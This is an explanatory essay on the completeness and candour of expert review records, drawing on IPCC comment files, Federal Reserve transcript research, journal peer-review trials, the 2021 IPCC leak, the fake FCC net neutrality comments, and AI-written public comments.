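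### The vice-chair's comments

All the gaps described so far could arise even if everyone followed the rules. Robertson has since made a more serious claim, that comments which the authors received and answered are missing from the file the IPCC published.

Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, then a vice-chair of Working Group III, made these comments on the first draft of chapter 3. Robertson (2025) used them in *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* to support his argument that the chapter depended too much on the models and made too little use of its authors from other fields. He described them as "publicly available".

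In an addendum posted to an online discussion group in July 2026, Robertson (2026) wrote that someone had since told him that her comments were not in the public file. He uploaded a spreadsheet that he said he had taken from the IPCC's internal document system while he was an author. By his account, it contains her comments, with replies acknowledged by Roberto Schaeffer, one of the chapter's two coordinating lead authors. He also uploaded the public version, which he had downloaded in January 2026, and called it "selectively altered".

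If he is right, this is a worse failure than a lazy response. A vice-chair is one of the working group's elected leaders, and few comments would interest an outside reader more than a leader's criticism of a chapter's balance. None of the methods for tracing a comment would have revealed the loss, because they all start from a comment in the file.

The evidence comes from Robertson, who has a strong interest in the result. He has been in open conflict with the co-chairs since at least 2022, and one of them, Skea, now chairs the IPCC. Robertson supplied the internal spreadsheet himself and points to its metadata as support, but metadata is editable. However, he had earlier described the comments as public, which suggests that he had not been planning this accusation. He seems more likely to have worked from the internal file and assumed that the IPCC had published the same thing.

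If the comments are missing, it may not be because somebody wanted to hide them. A row can drop out when staff convert or merge spreadsheets. The support unit might have decided that remarks from the group's own leadership weren't part of the expert review, which would be a bad decision but not necessarily a dishonest one. The comments could also be somewhere else, such as the separate file the IPCC published of comments on the first draft as a whole. That file lists each reviewer's country but not their name, so searching it for "Ürge-Vorsatz" would find nothing even if her comments were there.

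A reader could narrow this down by searching all the public files for her wording, then checking whether other rows of the internal spreadsheet are missing too. A technical fault is more likely if the missing rows are scattered among many reviewers, but if only hers are missing, somebody probably left them out deliberately. The IPCC could settle the question faster by releasing the original export from its comment system and explaining any rows it left out. Without that, people who repeat the claim should attribute it to Robertson.

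### A completeness test

Nobody can prove from a published file alone that it is complete. But a reader can find many of the likely gaps in a few days, using the Sixth Assessment's Working Group III report as a model:

1. **List the stages.** Write down every point at which someone could have objected, including informal drafts and the approval meeting, and mark the ones with no published file.
2. **Add up the rows.** The IPCC counted 21,703 comments on this group's first draft. The chapter files and the files for the rest of the report should together come close to that number.
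3. **Look for missing comment numbers, but in all the files at once.** In part of the chapter 1 file, one reviewer's comments run 430, 432, 434, 436. A gap in a single file therefore means very little.
4. **Compare formats and versions.** The IPCC supplies spreadsheets in case part of a PDF is unreadable. Keep dated copies of both, since an organisation can replace a file without telling anyone.
5. **Match the names.** The IPCC's *Annex V* (2022) lists the report's expert reviewers. If a listed reviewer has no comments in any file, it's worth sending them an email.
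6. **Count comments per page.** Find an expert to read the passages that hardly anyone commented on, beginning with those that support a statement in the summary.
7. **Ask reviewers for their own copies.** Compare what they sent with what the organisation published.

Apparent gaps at the fifth step often have ordinary explanations. The support unit for the Fifth Assessment agreed to list all 90 of the Dutch students as expert reviewers, but their comments went in as part of the Dutch government's review. Someone who searched for the students by name could easily have concluded that the IPCC had lost their comments.

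The seventh step is the most trouble, and it is the only one that can catch a row that somebody deleted before numbering and counting the rest. It doesn't require every reviewer to take part. If a share p of all comments is missing at random, the chance of finding at least one missing comment in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the comments are missing from the record, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing comment about 95% of the time. This calculation is much less useful if all the missing comments came from one person, because the sample would probably not include that person. So the tester should also write to the reviewers who were most critical of the draft, and to any who held a senior post in the organisation.

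## Whether publication makes people less candid

Reviewers' own copies can reveal a comment that an organisation lost or deleted, but not one that a reviewer chose not to write because the public would see it. How often that happens probably depends on what the organisation publishes, such as the comments, the commenters' names or the authors' discussions. The IPCC's working groups publish comments with names but keep the authors' discussions private. Some journals publish reviewers' reports without names, according to the 2015 survey *Emerging trends in peer review*. At the time of that survey, the medical journal BMJ gave authors their reviewers' names but did not publish them.

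| Published item | Why people might try harder | Why people might hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Strangers may check it | Opponents may quote it, and insiders may guess who wrote it |
| Commenter's name | Good comments earn credit and careless ones cost it | A colleague or possible employer may take offence |
| Authors' discussion | Nobody wants to look unprepared | Half-formed ideas and challenges to a senior colleague go on file |

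*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) summarises an economic theory of how publication affects candour on committees such as the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. In this theory, experts who care about their reputation prepare more when outsiders can judge their work. Those who are unsure of their ability also tend to agree with the group, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong together. But experts who are sure of their ability may exaggerate a disagreement to stand out. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether publication reduces dissent, which has to be checked against evidence.

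### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The closest evidence on deliberation comes from the FOMC. It has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and twelve presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks. Twelve of the 19 vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes no longer existed. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones too, after a five-year delay.

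Researchers can now compare what members said when they thought their meetings were private with what they said once they knew otherwise. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage made the comparison in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) by coding what each member said at meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan would propose an interest rate, the others would respond, and then the committee would vote. After 1993, members were less likely to say they disagreed with his proposal, even after the researchers allowed for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. In a 2004 working paper, Meade and Stasavage had found the same reluctance in what members said about the likely direction of future policy.

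The researchers used members' votes as a check. The Fed had always published the votes, so the release of transcripts gave members no new reason to vote differently. The researchers found no effect on votes in their statistical model.

The raw counts are less tidy. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, tabulated Ellen Meade's data for voting members, leaving out 1993 itself:

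| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreements voiced in discussion | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Votes against the proposal | 35 (11%) | 13 (4%) |

Voiced disagreement fell by almost half, but dissenting votes, which were public in both periods, fell even more steeply. Something other than the transcripts may therefore have made the committee more harmonious. Decisions may have become easier, though Swank and his co-authors argue that setting rates was, if anything, more complicated after 1993. New members may also have made a difference, because the Clinton administration was appointing governors with more academic backgrounds. Meade and Stasavage's statistical controls address some of these possibilities, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other simultaneous change.

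### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen and his co-authors studied the same eight years but restricted their main analysis to the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a computer model to sort the members' language into topics. They also split each meeting into two parts. In the economic discussion, members delivered views they had prepared over several weeks. In the policy discussion, Greenspan proposed a rate and the others had to react.

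| Average change per member after 1993 | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Up about 10% (weak evidence) | Up 30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 16% |
| Questions | No clear change | Down 29% |
| Numbers cited | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Members gave longer speeches with more data and asked each other fewer questions. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed brief interjections, which could explain part of the fall in the number of statements.

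To separate the effect of publication from everything else that changed, the researchers compared newcomers with veterans. A newcomer still has a reputation to make, so publication should affect a newcomer more. Their equation was

y = α + δ + ηE + φ(T × E) + ε.

Here y is a measure of how a member spoke at a meeting, such as the number of questions they asked. E is the member's years of experience in the Fed, and T is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. α accounts for each member's usual habits, and δ accounts for anything that affected everyone at a given meeting, such as a recession. η is the ordinary effect of experience, and ε is the unexplained part. The researchers were interested in φ, which measures whether publication changed the link between experience and behaviour.

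Publication had effects in both directions, as a comparison of two members 20 years apart in experience shows. In the economic discussion, the newcomer's use of numbers rose by 48% more than the veteran's, measured against the average before 1993, and the newcomer brought up a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, the newcomer's questions fell by 52% more and statements by 34% more, and the newcomer kept to a narrower range of topics. The newcomer's estimated chance of going along with Greenspan rose by 3.5% more.

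Meade and Stasavage measured only disagreement, so they could detect a harm from publication but not this benefit. Hansen's team found a narrower loss of dissent: newcomers became more agreeable relative to veterans, but the committee's average chance of agreeing did not change significantly. They estimated that average from the topics people talked about, which is weaker evidence of disagreement than what members said about the proposal. Meade and Stasavage's result therefore still stands, but it now gives weaker support to the view that publication silenced the whole committee.

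The researchers then asked which effect mattered more. They measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues went on to discuss, and found that newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. They conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. This is plausible, although a member can influence a discussion without improving the decision.

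An IPCC reviewer is more like a speaker in the economic discussion than one in the policy discussion, because the reviewer writes alone, has weeks to prepare, and doesn't have to speak straight after the chair. The authors who meet to decide how to handle the reviewer's comment are much more exposed to the pressures of the policy discussion.

### Whether the argument moved elsewhere

Swank and his co-authors modelled a committee whose members all want to look competent. In the model, able people tend to reach the same view, so open disagreement suggests that at least one member isn't very able. If the public can see the official meeting, members have a reason to argue in a private meeting first and then present a united front.

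Some of the evidence fits the explanation that governors moved their disagreements into private meetings. Governors work in the same buildings as the chair, unlike the regional presidents. Between the two periods, voting governors went from voicing 17 disagreements to 5, while voting presidents went from 31 to 22. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described how Greenspan visited governors one by one before meetings. Later Greenspan used a Monday board meeting, without the presidents, which Meyer called "a much truer give-and-take". But Meyer arrived after the transcripts became public, so he couldn't say whether publication had started the practice. Hansen's team found stronger results when they looked at presidents alone, which suggests that private meetings among governors don't explain those results.

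More recent work suggests that less dissent does not necessarily mean worse decisions. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, analysed 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before publication, governors disagreed with the chair's proposal 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that publication cut this by about ten percentage points, and cut disagreement among presidents by much less. They also estimate that when their words were published, members recommended the right policy more often in recessions and overall, but less often in booms.

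The proposed explanation is that members hid their policy biases to look competent and impartial. If a governor who always wants lower rates stops saying so at every meeting, the transcripts contain less dissent, but the committee has lost very little. The estimate of who was right depends on a simplified model in which the economy is in either a boom or a recession and members recommend either tight or loose policy, so it deserves more caution than the counts of disagreement.

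The same researchers found that some members had started to speak with a second audience in mind. After 1993, presidents were more inclined to favour lower interest rates when unemployment in their region was high relative to the national rate, but there was no clear sign of this before. Publication may have led them to take better account of local conditions, or just to show people in their region that they were doing so.

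The Fed may soon change its rules on publishing transcripts. Kevin Warsh, who became its chair in 2026, says in a book that releasing transcripts of the debate discourages the arguments that good policy needs. He would still record and publish the second day of each meeting, when members give their judgements, according to Kitco's *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate, Warsh says* (2026). In June he announced a task force on the Fed's communications (Fortune, 2026), but American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'* reported that he declined to say which practices he wanted to change. His proposal would let outsiders read each member's reasons but not the debate that came before. IPCC author responses also give reasons without the discussion behind them, but the reasons are those of the whole chapter team.

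### Signed and published reviews in journals

Journal reviewers are more like IPCC reviewers than central bankers are, because they comment on somebody else's draft. Journals are also easier to run experiments on than central banks.

In a trial at the BMJ published in 1999, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues asked randomly chosen reviewers to reveal their names to authors and let the others stay anonymous. The two groups wrote reviews of about the same quality, but 35% of those asked to be named declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. The BMJ relied on the result about quality when it gave up anonymous review in 1999, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*.

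Van Rooyen's 2010 trial came closer to testing publication itself. BMJ reviewers were by then already signing their reports to authors, and her team told some of them that the signed report might also appear on the journal's website. Review quality again did not differ significantly between the groups. The reviewers who expected publication spent about 25 minutes longer on their reviews. More than half of the people the team approached declined to take part.

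Reviewers at the British Journal of Psychiatry were more willing, and 245 of 322 (76%) agreed to sign. Their signed reviews scored about 5% higher for quality than unsigned ones. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*, a 2017 survey of the field, adds that the signed reviews were more courteous and took longer, and that reviewers who signed were more likely to recommend publication. That last result is hard to interpret, since they may have read the paper more fairly or may have wanted to avoid making an enemy.

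There is little evidence on whether openness makes reviews blander. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a 2025 review, describes one study in which journals' rules on naming made no appreciable difference to how much reviewers hedged. In another, most of twelve software engineers said they would write more "bland and cautious" reviews under their own names. This second finding is weak evidence because the sample was small and the engineers were predicting their own behaviour.

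*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of these studies. Five Elsevier journals published reviewers' reports in a pilot that ended in 2017. Reviewers could not opt out of publication, but they could choose whether to add their names. The researchers, one of whom worked for Elsevier, compared 18,525 reviews from before and during the pilot, and checked the results against five similar journals that had not taken part.

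Once the researchers allowed for trends over time, publication had no significant effect on willingness to review, recommendations or how long reviewers took. The share of invited reviewers who agreed to review did fall, from 43.6% to 30.9%, but it had been falling anyway, and the comparison journals showed a similar decline. The tone of the reports hardly changed, apart from slightly more positive language from men.

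Only 8.1% of the reviewers agreed to publish their names. These reviewers had recommended acceptance more often than the rest, so the signed reports alone make the reviews look more favorable than they were overall. Bravo and colleagues suspect that the other reviewers withheld their names to avoid retaliation, but did not ask them.

Reviewers in the pilot were probably also less nervous because the journals published reports only for papers they accepted. If a reviewer thought a paper was terrible and persuaded the editor to reject it, the report was never published. IPCC reviewers lack this protection because the IPCC publishes every formal comment.

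Journals seem to be moving towards publishing comments while leaving names optional. In June 2025 Nature announced that it would publish reviewers' reports and authors' replies with all newly submitted research papers it accepted. Previously, authors had chosen whether to publish them. Reviewers remain anonymous unless they choose otherwise.

### When the reviewer may want a job

An expert who reviews an assessment of AI risk may work for one of the companies it assesses, or hope to. Such a reviewer has reason to worry about the company's opinion, whereas a Fed president who dissents risks looking foolish to other economists. A young researcher who writes that a company's safety tests are weak, for example, may be criticising a future employer.

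Of these results, extra preparation seems the most likely to carry over. Fed members brought more data and BMJ reviewers spent more time, and a reviewer who wants to impress a company also has a reason to get the technical details right. But a well-prepared reviewer isn't necessarily frank, and can write an excellent comment on a statistical test while leaving out the more damaging point that the company ran the wrong test.

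The reassuring result from the Elsevier journals carries over less well, because it depended on anonymity. Few outsiders may know a particular AI system well enough to criticise it in detail, so the company could often guess who wrote an unsigned comment. Anonymity can also fail by accident. In November 2025 a software fault at OpenReview, a website that handles reviewing for many machine-learning conferences, exposed the names of reviewers who had been promised anonymity, some of whom had presumably criticised papers by people who would later interview them for jobs.

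Refusals would also do more damage to an assessment of one company's training methods than to a journal. When a reviewer turns down a journal, the editor can usually find another, and the BMJ got reviews of the same quality from the people who agreed. For the assessment, there may be only a handful of qualified reviewers, and those who know the most may also have the most to lose by signing. The BMJ trials would not have detected this loss, because the researchers could grade only the reviews that people wrote.

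Newcomers at the Fed became more agreeable relative to veterans, which is a reason to worry most about junior researchers. The Elsevier pilot gives this some support. Reviewers without a doctorate or a professorship, who were probably younger or worked outside universities, became relatively more willing to review when they knew the journal would publish the reports. They also gave more favourable recommendations. They may have welcomed the chance of recognition, or been reluctant to offend. Delaying publication might not help junior researchers much. Fed members changed their behaviour even though the transcripts would stay private for five years, and a doctoral student may well still be looking for jobs five years later.

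Anonymity has a different drawback when reviewers already work at an AI company, because readers need to know who employs them to judge a comment that defends the employer's product or attacks a competitor's. None of these studies tested disclosing reviewers' employers but not their names. That might protect someone at a large company but would do little for someone at a firm with ten staff.

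## How comments are used strategically, and what limits it

Publishing review comments may make nervous reviewers hold back, but it also gives an audience to those who want one. Strategic commenting takes at least five forms, and publication is the main cause of only one. Two other features of a review often matter more. Open registration lets almost anyone comment, and the duty to respond requires authors to spend time on every comment.

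| Form | Open registration | Duty to respond | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding the authors | Supplies the commenters | Main cause, because every comment costs the authors time | Adds little |
| Pressing for softer or stronger wording | Lets companies and campaigners join in, though governments can comment anyway | Guarantees a hearing | Probably discourages it, since others can see who asked |
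| Promoting one's own papers | Lets in anyone who has written one | Makes the authors consider the paper | Adds little, because the reward is a citation in the report |
| Commenting to be quoted later | Lets in critics who want a platform | Produces a rejection to quote | Main cause |
| Claiming the title of expert reviewer | Main cause | Adds nothing | A list of reviewers is enough to prove the claim |

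Flooding the authors with comments works because a comment takes less effort to write than to answer. A reviewer can object to a paragraph in a minute, and the authors may need an hour to find and read the papers the reviewer cites. This imbalance would exist even if the IPCC kept every comment secret.

The IPCC names its expert reviewers in an annex to each report, so someone who registered and corrected one comma can truthfully claim to have been an IPCC expert reviewer. A listener may well assume that the IPCC chose this person for their expertise, or that the authors took their advice.

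People who comment in order to be quoted need their comments published, since they want to show others what the authors refused to do. Even reviewers with no such plan may think about later readers. Marcel Wissenburg, of Radboud University, wrote in a review comment on one Sixth Assessment chapter that its silence on nuclear power "will be used to argue" that the IPCC is politically biased. He seems to have meant this as a warning, not a threat. The authors replied that the report covered nuclear power elsewhere.

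### Self-interest in one chapter's comments

Wissenburg's comment is in the IPCC file for the second draft of chapter 1 of Working Group III's report. The same file contains many milder examples of self-interest. Several reviewers recommended papers they had helped to write. The chapter's authors turned down one that Paul Brockway had co-written because it covered only energy efficiency in the UK and Ghana. They rejected another, by Francesco Gonella and colleagues, because the section had to be short. They called Stefano Battiston's paper "Interesting!" but promised nothing. Paolo Bertoldi of the European Commission wanted the chapter to mention data centres' electricity use, and cited one of his own papers. Another Commission official sent a nearly identical comment, and the chapter's authors accepted both.

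Some of this is legitimate, since someone who has published on a subject is more likely than others to notice that a chapter has left it out. The authors also seem to have judged the papers by whether they fitted the text, which is the right test.

The comments on nuclear power look more like a campaign. Rauli Partanen, of Think Atom, and Eero Hirvijoki, of Aalto University, sent matching objections to five passages and cited several of the same papers. They may have worked together, or just have read the same literature. The authors changed the draft's call for a shift "towards renewable energy" to one towards a low-carbon energy system, as two other reviewers had also asked. But they refused to give nuclear power a larger role in the chapter's illustrative pathways, saying that most of the literature suggests a modest one.

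Reviewers on both sides of the nuclear debate objected to a draft sentence suggesting that modern reactors could be ready to supply economical power on a large scale, but might fail if financial, safety and regulatory risks were badly managed. A French anti-nuclear campaigner objected to "economical". Mark Jacobson, a Stanford engineer known for arguing that the world can run entirely on renewable energy, objected to "could be ready". Partanen and an American lawyer objected to "may fail". The authors wrote "Accepted" beside all four comments and shortened the passage. They mostly avoided the argument by saying less, so a reader who counted acceptances would wrongly conclude that both sides had won.

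### The 2021 leak

In October 2021, days before the UN climate summit in Glasgow, somebody leaked comments on the second-order draft of the same report to Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative journalism unit. The leak contained more than 32,000 comments, according to il manifesto, and the IPCC counted 32,555 for that round, so the leak probably included nearly all of them. Onmanorama's (2021) figure of over 51,000 for the round seems to be a mix-up, because it matches the count for Working Group I's second draft.

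Unearthed's *Leaked documents reveal the fossil fuel and meat producing countries lobbying* (2021) concentrated on requests from governments with something to lose:

| Commenter | Request | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Omit a statement that the energy sector should rapidly phase out all fossil fuels | It undermined carbon-capture technologies and limited decision-makers' options |
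| OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation | Delete a sentence calling for more effort to phase out fossil fuels | It was not "policy-neutral" |
| Australia | Delete a passage on fossil-fuel companies' campaigns against climate policy | It was a "political viewpoint made to seem factual" |
| Japan | Delete a paragraph on how soon coal and gas plants would have to close | The dates depended on other sectors' emissions, on how much the plants ran and on carbon capture |
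| Brazil | Delete a claim that plant-based diets can cut emissions by up to 50% compared with a typical Western diet | Plant-based diets are not necessarily healthy or sustainable |
| Argentina | Delete references to red-meat taxes and "Meatless Monday" | They were "biased concepts" |

The industries these requests would have helped are obvious, but the requests differ in merit. Japan's objection was scientifically reasonable, because closure dates do depend on such assumptions. Australia's was weak, because the passage cited several academic studies and the official offered none against them. Chapter 1 of the published report still describes the campaigns in the United States and Australia as perhaps the best known of their kind.

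Unearthed also found that most of the government comments it analysed were constructive. The published files give the same impression. In the parts of the chapter 1 file on scenarios and technology, Saudi Arabia asked for a clearer section structure and corrected "others" to "other". The authors restructured the section. Australia proposed a more accurate sentence on why the Paris Agreement leaves out international aviation and shipping, and the authors used its wording almost unchanged. In the chapter 14 file, Australia asked for more on unsustainable consumption, which a coal lobbyist would be unlikely to request. The authors thought it belonged in another chapter.

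The chapter 1 authors did soften their text on diet. The draft stated that a more vegetarian diet could cut emissions without compromising quality of life. A French reviewer objected that giving up meat obviously makes life worse for many people, and Argentina asked for an example from another sector, for balance. The authors added transport and wrote instead that such shifts could "influence the quality of life". The reviewer may have had a fair point about the evidence, but a reader learns less from the new wording, which leaves open whether the influence is good or bad.

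Governments also pressed for a stronger text. Jamaica wanted to drop a set of illustrative pathways that relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide later. It called their inclusion "quite disturbing", and the authors dropped them.

A government's interests are therefore a poor guide to whether its comment is legitimate. Saudi Arabia asked the authors to eliminate phrases such as "the need for urgent and accelerated mitigation actions". Germany asked them to revise every statement in the Technical Summary that used words like "need", "must" and "should", arguing that such words prescribed policy. According to the IPCC file, the authors accepted Germany's request. Few people would suspect Germany of protecting oil exporters, but both governments could appeal to the rule that the IPCC informs policy and does not prescribe it.

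The IPCC defended its process on similar grounds, telling Unearthed that it guarded against lobbying "from all quarters" through balanced author teams, a review open to all and decisions by consensus. It also said that authors have no obligation to adopt government comments, Mining Technology reported. Australia called the claims of interference "categorically false", according to SBS's *Australia rejects leaked claims it lobbied to change major UN climate report*.

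Norway gave a more detailed answer because the BBC had included it among the countries seeking changes on carbon capture. In a public statement, *IPCC* (2021), the Norwegian Environment Agency denied that Norway wanted to hide the message about phasing out fossil fuels. It explained that Norway's electricity is already renewable, so its new carbon-capture projects deal with industry and waste, while projects elsewhere are often attached to power stations. Norway wanted the report to reflect this difference, which is a sensible request but also serves its interests as an oil and gas producer.

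### Whether publication caused the lobbying

The leak shows that governments lobby through review comments, but not that they do so because the IPCC publishes them. According to the IPCC, this round of review ran from 18 January to 14 March 2021, and the commenting governments could have known that their comments would eventually become public. But the quoted requests don't seem to have been written for an audience. Australia responded to the publicity by denying that it had interfered, which suggests that it hadn't wanted credit for its comments.

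Industry was also trying to influence the IPCC long before the comments went online. DeSmog's *How Big Oil Tried to Capture the UN Intergovernmental Panel* (2019) draws on internal papers from the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group backed by fossil-fuel interests in the 1990s and early 2000s. It reports that the group spent hundreds of thousands of dollars trying to influence major scientific reports. According to DeSmog, the group had more input into the full reports than into the summaries, so it stressed that the full reports were peer-reviewed and then selectively quoted their passages on uncertainty. These lobbyists, too, commented in order to have something to quote later, but they quoted the IPCC's text rather than their own comments.

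Publication probably makes such lobbying harder. Benjamin Franta, who studies the fossil-fuel industry's lobbying, says in DW's *Lobbying threat to global climate action* that lobbying "is most effective if nobody knows that you're doing it". But publication could also encourage it, since a government might want its farmers or miners to see it defending them, much as some Federal Reserve presidents began to speak up for their own regions once transcripts became public. A fair test would compare the same governments' comments before and after a publication rule took effect. The leak doesn't allow this comparison because it covers one round under one rule.

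Outsiders can look for patterns in the published comments. In a preliminary conference draft, *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2024) analysed 2,826 comments from 42 countries on the report's final draft summary, which went out after the leak. They checked whether each government had made at least one substantive comment on each of the summary's 135 paragraphs. The likelihood of such a comment rose by one to eight percentage points for each additional percentage point of national income from oil rents (roughly, oil revenue minus production costs). They found no such link for purely editorial comments.

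The range is wide because the result depends heavily on which other factors the researchers controlled for. The study also left out governments that sent no comments, and it counted requests for a stronger text together with requests for a weaker one. Saint Kitts and Nevis, Jamaica and Saint Lucia, all small island states at risk from climate change, were among the frequent commenters. The figures suggest that governments comment more when they have more at stake, which isn't surprising or, by itself, improper.

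Bayer and Crippa could do this work only because the IPCC had released the comments. The IPCC's *Downloads* page for the report lists comments and responses for the final government round, although the IPCC promises no written responses for that round. But the comments came out after the Glasgow climate summit, too late for anyone who wanted to know beforehand what governments were asking for. Unearthed gave this delay as a reason for publishing the leaked comments. It also expected the IPCC to remove the commenters' names, and was mostly wrong about that. The chapter files name the expert reviewers and their employers, and identify governments by ministry.

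### People who send a great many comments

Vincent Gray, a retired New Zealand coal chemist who rejected the IPCC's main conclusions, is the best-known high-volume commenter. By his own account, he sent 1,898 comments on Working Group I's part of the Fourth Assessment. The working group reported more than 30,000 comments from over 650 reviewers, so his would be about 6% of the total and about 40 times the average per reviewer. The published tables attach a name to each comment, so readers can check his figure by counting the rows.

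Gray also used the title of expert reviewer when he attacked the IPCC in public. His case therefore combines flooding, use of the title and commenting for an audience. Nobody can tell from the number of comments whether he meant to waste the authors' time, as he may have sincerely believed that the report contained 1,898 mistakes.

Other people comment at length because they know the subject. In the IPCC's file for the Technical Summary, the first 22 comments are all by Michael Grubb, a British economist who was also one of the coordinating lead authors of chapter 1. The summary's authors marked 13 "accepted" and nine "noted", mostly with a few words of explanation. In response, they shortened the 130-page draft and added a box on what climate policies had achieved. If the IPCC had allowed only ten comments per person, it would have lost most of Grubb's comments as well as most of Gray's.

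### The net neutrality docket

US federal agencies have a lighter duty to respond than IPCC authors. They must publish proposed rules, take comments from anybody and answer the significant ones, meaning those that raise a point that could change the decision. They can answer a thousand copies of a letter in one paragraph, or leave them unanswered if the letter raises no such point. They also generally post comments online while the consultation is open, so commenters can write for an audience of other commenters and the press.

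In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received about 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake:

| Source | Fake comments | Side |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign that broadband companies paid for | About 8.5 million | For repeal |
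| One 19-year-old college student, using software and invented names | About 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | About 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The broadband campaign hired marketing firms to collect signatures by offering people rewards such as gift cards. Nearly all of these firms instead faked the consent and put real people's names on comments those people had never seen. The Attorney General's office did not find that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, but it concluded that they wanted to create an appearance of popular support.

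The duty to respond can't have been the main cause here, because the FCC didn't have to answer each comment. The campaigners wanted a large number to point to. They could send the comments because the process was open to anyone, and immediate publication let everyone watch the total rise.

The fakes had little visible effect on the decision. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017, saying it had relied on the substance of the comments, not their number. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent parts back to the FCC, partly because the agency had not properly addressed warnings about public safety from local governments and others. A few reasoned comments therefore had more effect than millions of copied ones. The greater harm was probably to the people whose names the firms had stolen, and to the roughly four million people whose real comments were buried among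 the fakes.

### Comments that AI writes and sorts

The student's software mainly invented names. Language models can now also vary the wording, so identical text no longer reveals a campaign. Max Weiss, then at Harvard, tested this in 2019 with GPT-2, a very weak model by present standards. He submitted 1,001 machine-written comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's health-insurance programme for low-income people, more than half of all the comments received. The people he surveyed did no better than guessing when asked to tell them from human comments. He then told the officials and withdrew the comments.

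A more recent case comes from a real campaign against rules to phase out gas water heaters and furnaces in the Los Angeles area. The regional air-quality regulator voted 7–5 against the rules in June 2025, and the Los Angeles Times later reported that opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy tools. The regulator's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the comments. That check was too small to show how many comments were false, and the board might have rejected the rules anyway. But regulators can test a suspicious batch this way with little effort, by asking some of the supposed senders whether they wrote the comments.

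Using AI to help write a comment isn't dishonest in itself. A hydrologist who writes poor English may state an objection much more clearly with a model's help, and the authors should still answer it. But the effort of writing plausible technical comments used to discourage people slightly from flooding a review with them, and AI removes almost all of that effort. IPCC-style reviews are more vulnerable to flooding than US agencies are, because their authors promise to answer every comment and would have to check any papers the AI cited, including ones that don't exist.

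Officials have also begun to sort comments with AI. In May 2025 the British government announced that its tool Consult had analysed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and had identified nearly the same themes as officials did. The government was assessing its own software, and on an easier task than sorting comments on a scientific report. Officials running a consultation mostly want to know what many people think, so misfiling one response does little harm. The most valuable comment on a report may be the only one of its kind, like David Saltz's remark that the glacier chapter contradicted itself, and it could easily be overlooked under a theme called "requests for clarification".

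### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to group duplicates. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies consider using software for this. Grouping takes little work when comments are identical, but more once people or language models reword them, because somebody then has to decide whether two comments make the same point. A good record would keep every original in the group so that outsiders can check that decision.

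Authors can also write one answer per argument, as they already do informally. In the chapter 1 file, they gave exactly the same long rejection to six reviewers who objected to the word "geoengineering", explaining that journalists, campaigners and scientists all use it. This saved them from writing six explanations. But Norway, one of the six, had also argued that the report's agreed outline assigned one form of geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the Earth) to another chapter, and the shared answer didn't address that. Someone therefore has to check each comment for anything a shared answer leaves out.

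Requiring evidence discourages idle objections and gives authors something definite to check. But it would also have excluded Saltz, who noticed the contradiction without needing a reference. The rule would favor reviewers with papers to promote over those without access to a university library. It makes more sense to ask for evidence when a reviewer disputes a fact, and for a page and line number when the reviewer has found a contradiction.

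Declared interests help readers more than they help authors. In the file of comments on the report as a whole, the IPCC gives reviewers' names and countries but not their employers. It lists Aniceto Zaragoza, who wanted changes to the definitions and cited research on how cement absorbs carbon dioxide, as a reviewer from Spain. He was the director general of the Spanish cement makers' association. His comment may have been sound, and the authors gave a reason for rejecting it, but a reader would want to know about his job. But people may also use a declaration as an excuse to ignore a good argument. Authors have interests too. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that ties of nationality between authors and commenting governments can bias a report.

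Identity checks would have stopped most of the fake net neutrality comments. Even a confirmation email to each sender might have caught many of the stolen names, though a determined faker can create working addresses. Stricter checks, such as requiring an official document or a workplace address, take staff time and deter people who have good reason to be careful, such as an employee criticising their own company. The organisation can deter fewer of these people by verifying names privately and not publishing them. Identity checks also can't stop a real person from submitting 500 comments that a model wrote.

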